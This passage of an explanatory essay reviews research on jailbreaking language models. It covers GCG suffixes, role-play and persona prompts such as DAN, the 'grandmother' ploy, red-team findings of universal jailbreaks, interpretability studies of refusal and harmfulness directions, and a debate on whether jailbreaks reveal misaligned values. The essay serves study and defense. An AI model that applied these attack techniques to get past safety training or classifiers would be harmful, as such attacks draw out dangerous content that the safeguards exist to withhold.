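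Developers had trained those six models by preference optimization, which covers feedback training and other methods that learn from comparisons between better and worse answers. Such models were often hard to break even when the search for suffixes ran directly on them. After up to 24 hours of search on Llama-2-13B-Chat, suffixes raised the attack success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers broke much sooner. After 100 search steps, their success rates had risen by at least 40 points, while the rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models had not risen.

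The stage of training evidently doesn't determine how robust a model is. In the most controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained one small model on the same data in two ways, with preference optimization and on example answers, and the two versions were about equally vulnerable. They suggest that scale and data may also matter. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by how much computing an attacker needs, reports that preference optimization and reinforcement learning left later versions of Tulu 3 less robust than a version trained on example answers, on which GCG could not reach a 50 percent risk of harmful answers within its computing budget.

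Zou and colleagues' 84 percent success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat is also hard to reconcile with the difficulty researchers later had in attacking such models. Luck may be part of the reason, since separate runs of GCG on the same model can give very different results. The choice of requests may matter too. Zou and colleagues drew theirs from a collection in which 25 instructions contain the word "bomb", and Meade and colleagues used a more varied selection. When Meade and colleagues used the original procedure, they got similar results on the four models both teams had tested. They also saw transfer to GPT-3.5 but little to GPT-4.

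The scoring method makes an even larger difference. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran GCG against Vicuna-7B on 50 requests. The success rate was 90 percent when they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase, 36 percent with a trained classifier, and 34 percent when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. On Llama 2, the three rates were 34, 4 and 18 percent. The stricter judges can also make mistakes, and the team had no human labels to show which was more accurate. But many of the high success rates from 2023 probably include replies of little use.

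A single refusal can make a model look safer than it is. Safety training had made harmful answers from Llama 2 rare but had not eliminated them. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the model each unchanged request 100 times, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

### Can training remove the weakness?

Zou and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether developers could train models against these attacks without making them less capable. The obvious method is adversarial training, in which the model would learn to refuse requests with suffixes that had just defeated it. But finding those suffixes with GCG takes a lot of compute. The original settings need about 256,000 tests for each suffix, and the search has to start again because training changes the model.

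OpenAI now uses other language models as attackers that write prompts meant to defeat its models, and some of these prompts become training data. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attackers wrote prompts of this kind to get past earlier GPT models, so the comparison favours the newer one. But half the prompts in each of the card's fixed tests came from an attacker that supplied no training data. Astra's high refusal rates there are evidence that its robustness extends beyond the attacks it was trained on.

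The system card also describes a harder test, in which attackers hold a conversation, read the replies and change their approach. Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt in a given budget. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in n attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. A model therefore needs a very low failure rate to withstand a persistent attacker. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers too, although they were quite different from the ones used in its training.

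OpenAI ran these tests without its safety classifiers, separate systems that detect and can block dangerous requests and replies. Zou and colleagues expected little from such detectors, because similar ones for image classifiers had all failed, but developers now rely on them heavily. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the main model's activations, so they can use what the model has computed about a request. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to one chip running for about 80 years, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests.

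Classifiers make it harder to say what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model released with different levels of safeguards, so an attack could fail on one and succeed on the other. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of the earlier Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real one. The company has since drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale runs from 0 to 4 and takes into account how much capability an attacker gains and how broad the gain is.

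### How robust are the leading models?

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models and measures how much work its experts need to break their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Davies also reports that protection is uneven, with jailbreaks taking 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The team eventually broke every system it tested.

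These times are for skilled attackers who may have unusual help, so an outsider would probably need longer. For one set of tests on biological safeguards, OpenAI removed some protections from the models it gave the institute, and switched off selected defences so that testers could probe the rest separately.

In February 2026, the institute published an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that drew out prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

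Greater capability does not seem to explain the progress. Davies found that scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He credited the gains to engineering effort. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that size did not predict robustness among seven open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Both results agree with Wei and colleagues' prediction that scaling alone would not solve the problem.

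The kinds of attack that still work have changed, at least for Anthropic's models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on three Claude models using 7,826 harmful requests. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises for a request, the kind of attack that worked with Base64 in 2023, almost never succeeded. Attacks that kept revising the prompt in response to the model's replies caused most of the remaining failures. On the two types of attack run against all three models, the success rate was 2.72 percent for Fable 5, 5.76 percent for Opus 4.8 and 8.19 percent for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

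## Does a jailbroken model become another character?

A jailbroken model gives answers the Assistant would normally refuse to give. On the persona account, it does so because the prompt has led it to simulate a different character. This is a natural explanation of role-play jailbreaks, but it does not easily explain why gibberish suffixes work.

### The persona account at its strongest

Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author who can write many characters. To predict what the people in its pretraining text will say next, a model must represent something of each person's aims and manner. Much of the evidence for their account comes from odd side effects of later training. For example, a model trained to put security flaws into code may also start to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common except that the same sort of person might do both,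 so their account predicts that training on one will encourage the other.

Prompts seem able to shift the same traits. Marks and colleagues cite research that found internal directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and showed that training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt all shift a model along these directions. A prompt might therefore also bring out a character that doesn't refuse.

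The idea can be put as a formula:

p(refusal | prompt) = Σ p(c | prompt) · p(refusal | c, prompt),

where the sum runs over the personas c that the model might simulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant refuses a harmful request 99 percent of the time and a lawless character refuses it 1 percent of the time. If a jailbreak cuts the Assistant's share from 100 to 10 percent, the refusal rate falls to about 11 percent. But a jailbreak could get the same result by making the Assistant itself refuse less often. The persona account needs the first kind of change, and an attack success rate can't show which kind has happened.

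Marks and colleagues don't claim that personas explain everything a model does. A small share of internal features exist only in models trained further after pretraining, and these often relate to refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also avoids some harmful content outside any dialogue. When given a document that began like instructions for making a biological weapon, it changed the subject every time. Safety training may therefore have some effects that remain when the model changes character.

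### One prompt, two explanations

Neither of the 2023 papers tested the persona account. Wei and colleagues only list an essay on the "Waluigi effect" among online discussions of jailbreaks. The essay argues that training a model to play a well-behaved character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Zou and colleagues write that an affirmative opening switches the model into a kind of "mode" in which it produces harmful content, but they don't say whether this mode is a character.

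Both accounts can explain DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known role-play prompt that tells the model to act as an AI without rules. Wei and colleagues treat it as a case of competing objectives, since it gives detailed instructions, insists that the model follow them and has the reply start with DAN's name. On the persona account, the model simulates the character those instructions describe, who would answer anything. Both accounts can also explain why Claude v1.3 resisted role-play, because training could have taught the model to refuse that format or made the Assistant character harder to displace.

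### Are suffixes just bugs?

Adversarial suffixes should be easier to interpret, because they don't describe anyone. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that suffixes appear to be in tension with their persona account, since they doubt that a language model expects the Assistant to be more helpful towards people who type gibberish. They answer that suffixes exploit "bugs" in the network, which corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant. They compare this to making a character in a story act differently by getting the author drunk. So even on their account, a model jailbroken by a suffix has not become another character.

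Part of their answer is that once a reply begins with the agreeable opening that GCG searches for, the model infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly. Wei and colleagues explain prefix injection in a very similar way. Both explanations predict that harmful answers will follow agreeable openings, as Qi and colleagues found. The persona version adds that the model treats the continuation as a character's behaviour, but those results would look the same even if it didn't.

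The argument also doesn't explain why gibberish makes the agreeable opening likely. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes draw attention away from the request, which is a better start on an explanation and doesn't rely on characters. They also found that most suffixes do more than produce the opening.

Marks and colleagues say what would count against the persona account. Without such a test, calling suffixes bugs could make the account hard to refute, since any awkward result might be a bug. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know any better. Neither explanation shows that the author has stopped portraying the character, but using the number as a coded message to the reader would. Marks and colleagues apply the first two explanations to a model's strange errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word, and nothing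 about suffixes suggests a hidden purpose.

But if suffixes work because the network has limited abilities, more capable models should resist them better. Davies found that capability explained little of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, though that result wasn't specific to suffixes.

### Taking role-play apart

Role-play prompts usually combine a character with a scene and instructions about the answer, and any of these parts could be what defeats the refusal. To separate their effects, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four role-play prompts set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise and historical case analysis. They divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario and task instructions, then tested all eight combinations on four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

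Adding the scenario to the task instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points. These are averages over the four models, the four prompts and two collections of harmful requests. The scenario and the instructions had larger effects together than separately.

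This is hard to explain on a simple persona account, which predicts that most of a jailbreak's effect comes from naming a new character. However, the personas were professional roles, and a rule-free character like DAN might have a larger effect. The researchers also added the persona to prompts that already worked on many requests, which left less room for improvement. A persona theorist could reply that a scene in a military intelligence office implies a character even if the prompt doesn't name one.

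Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for a sign of harm inside the models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from those for the harmful ones. If d is this difference for plain requests and d′ is the difference when the requests are inside a role-play prompt, the score

ρ = (d′ · d) / ‖d‖²

is near 1 when the original difference keeps its strength and near 0 when it has mostly gone. For requests that the models refused when asked plainly but not in role-play, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself. At the formatting tokens where the answer begins, it was 0.09 to 0.14. When the models kept refusing despite the role-play, the score at those tokens was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The models therefore continued to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but much less of this distinction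 was present where the reply started.

Changing the activity at those tokens changed the models' behaviour. When the team replaced the output of three attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with what it would have been without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. But a similar edit, which shifted activity towards its average without the scenario, also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

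The internal scores cover only three of the models and one collection of requests. For two of those models, the plain prompts included a standard system message that the role-play prompts lacked, so the two conditions differed in more than role-play. Gemma's prompts had no such message in either condition, and it showed the same pattern. The scores also don't show how information passes from the request to the reply, or whether it normally passes that way.

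### The Assistant Axis

The best evidence for the persona account comes from experiments that measure how far a model has moved from the Assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded their average activations in each. The main difference among the roles was how much they resembled the Assistant. The team defined the Assistant Axis as

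v = average activation (default Assistant) − average activation (other roles).

Some of this axis seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers pushed two pretrained models along it, the models' self-descriptions shifted towards supportive professions such as therapist and consultant.

Lu and colleagues then tried 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt that told the model to adopt a persona likely to answer it. These attacks succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the questions alone. Pushing the models towards the Assistant made harmful answers much less common. Instead of refusing, the models usually engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, such as suggesting a boycott when asked how to disrupt a business. This looks more like a change of character than a restored refusal.

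A gentler method, activation capping, intervenes only when a model has drifted too far. At chosen layers, it replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v now has length 1 and τ is the lowest permitted position on the axis. If h is already above τ, nothing changes, and otherwise the formula moves it up to τ. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B without lowering their overall scores on four tests of ability. Because the team chose the best settings using these same tests, the benefit on new prompts could be smaller.

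How harmful a model's answers are depends on the character it plays as well as its distance from the Assistant. In another experiment, models first played a role and then received a harmful question. Those that had moved further from the Assistant tended to give more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant. The persona account predicts this difference, whereas an account based on a general weakening of refusal would not.

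All the jailbreaks Lu and colleagues tested in these experiments assign the model a persona. They did not test suffixes, Base64 or plain prefix injection, so their results show only that a change of character contributes to attacks designed to produce one. The models were also much less capable than the leading systems, and either had no reasoning training or ran with reasoning switched off.

### Do different jailbreaks work in the same way?

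Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found a good deal of overlap in the effects of role-play and suffixes inside a model, though one might expect these to differ if role-play changes the character and suffixes exploit a bug. For each type of jailbreak, they calculated a jailbreak vector, the average difference in activations between the same requests with and without the jailbreak. They then took successful jailbreaks and subtracted vectors from the model's activations, including vectors made from other types of jailbreak.

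The table shows the percentage of these jailbreaks that still succeeded on the four models they studied most closely.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Same vectors without the harmfulness direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

Subtracting the vector made from GCG suffixes stopped every attack, including role-play, on the three models where the team tried it. It also had side effects, especially for Qwen, whose accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by as much as 16 points.

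One explanation for the overlap is that jailbreaks make a request seem less harmful to the model. Ball and colleagues tested this by removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors (middle column of results), which made the vectors much less effective on every model except MPT. The jailbreaks that most suppressed the harmfulness signal were not the most successful, and they conclude that suppressing it is a central shared mechanism but not the only one.

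The overlap doesn't settle the dispute about personas, because any two attacks that stop a model from refusing will share at least the absence of a refusal signal. Role-play could remove that signal by introducing a new character, and a suffix could remove it by diverting attention. The study also left out Base64, one of the clearest examples of mismatched generalization.

The signal that Ball and colleagues call harmfulness may be partly a refusal signal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last formatting token before the reply clustered by whether the model would refuse. Ball and colleagues took their main measurement at the end of the instruction, close to the formatting tokens. When they averaged over the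 whole prompt instead, most models showed a weaker drop in harmfulness.

Zhao and colleagues checked that the two directions had different effects by asking models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in some layers of two newer models.

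Zhao and colleagues report that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues' results on role-play suggest the same. On the persona account, this would be expected of a character who recognises the harm and doesn't mind. The robustness account is that safety training tied refusal to more familiar prompts, so the request fails to trigger it.

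### What do jailbreaks show about a model's values?

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay of February 2026, argues that a model has the wrong values if it represents a request as harmful and answers it anyway. Inner misalignment means that a model trained to behave well has learned some other objective, which leads to bad behaviour when conditions change. The essay concentrates on blatant cases, such as requests for nerve agent recipes. Training clearly penalises answers to these requests, models appear to recognise that answering is wrong, and companies have strong reasons to prevent it. Yet simple tricks, such as translating the request or changing its tense, have kept working. The essay infers that models learned narrow substitutes for the rule against helping people cause serious harm.

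The essay disputes the view that capable models will acquire human values almost by default, because those values are so common in their training text. It argues that if this were true, such a simple and heavily reinforced rule should have been among the easiest to learn. It also rejects the suggestion that jailbreaks are merely failures of robustness, because the models seem to know the rule they break.

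The research on harmfulness signals gives this premise some support, but only for certain jailbreaks. Having a signal that separates harmful from harmless requests is also not the same as knowing a moral rule. The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, too. Jailbreaks show that refusal generalizes poorly, but a model could have learned a shallow habit of refusing without acquiring a rival objective. Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens fits that possibility well. Newer models have also become much harder to jailbreak, although the essay addresses this objection by arguing that success after years of effort would not make alignment easy.

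A commenter on the essay objects that alignment is a property of agents, which have preferences, and that a language model is not a single agent. It can simulate many personas, some aligned and others not, so asking whether the model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. When DAN answers a harmful request, the Assistant's values haven't changed, because the Assistant isn't the one answering. The commenter accepts that some jailbreaks work without a change of persona, but says that many of these deceive the Assistant. For instance, a user might claim that their late grandmother used to sing them a napalm recipe as a lullaby. Believing this story would make the Assistant gullible, but its values may still be good.

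Jeremy Andreoletti, defending the essay's argument, agrees that alignment makes more sense as a property of agents, but replies that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. Alignment by default would then require that it be easy both to give one persona good values and to make that persona dominant even when users try to displace it. Andreoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence that making the persona dominant is not easy, but weak evidence that giving it good values is not. The commenter agrees about the difficulty of making the persona dominant, and cites Lu and colleagues' work as a sign of progress.

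The quality of the Assistant's own values is still in dispute. Deception can't explain why gibberish suffixes work, because they contain no false information. If Marks and colleagues are right that the model is still simulating the Assistant in these cases, the Assistant is the character giving the harmful answer. Whether that counts against its values depends on how seriously one takes their comparison with a drunken author.
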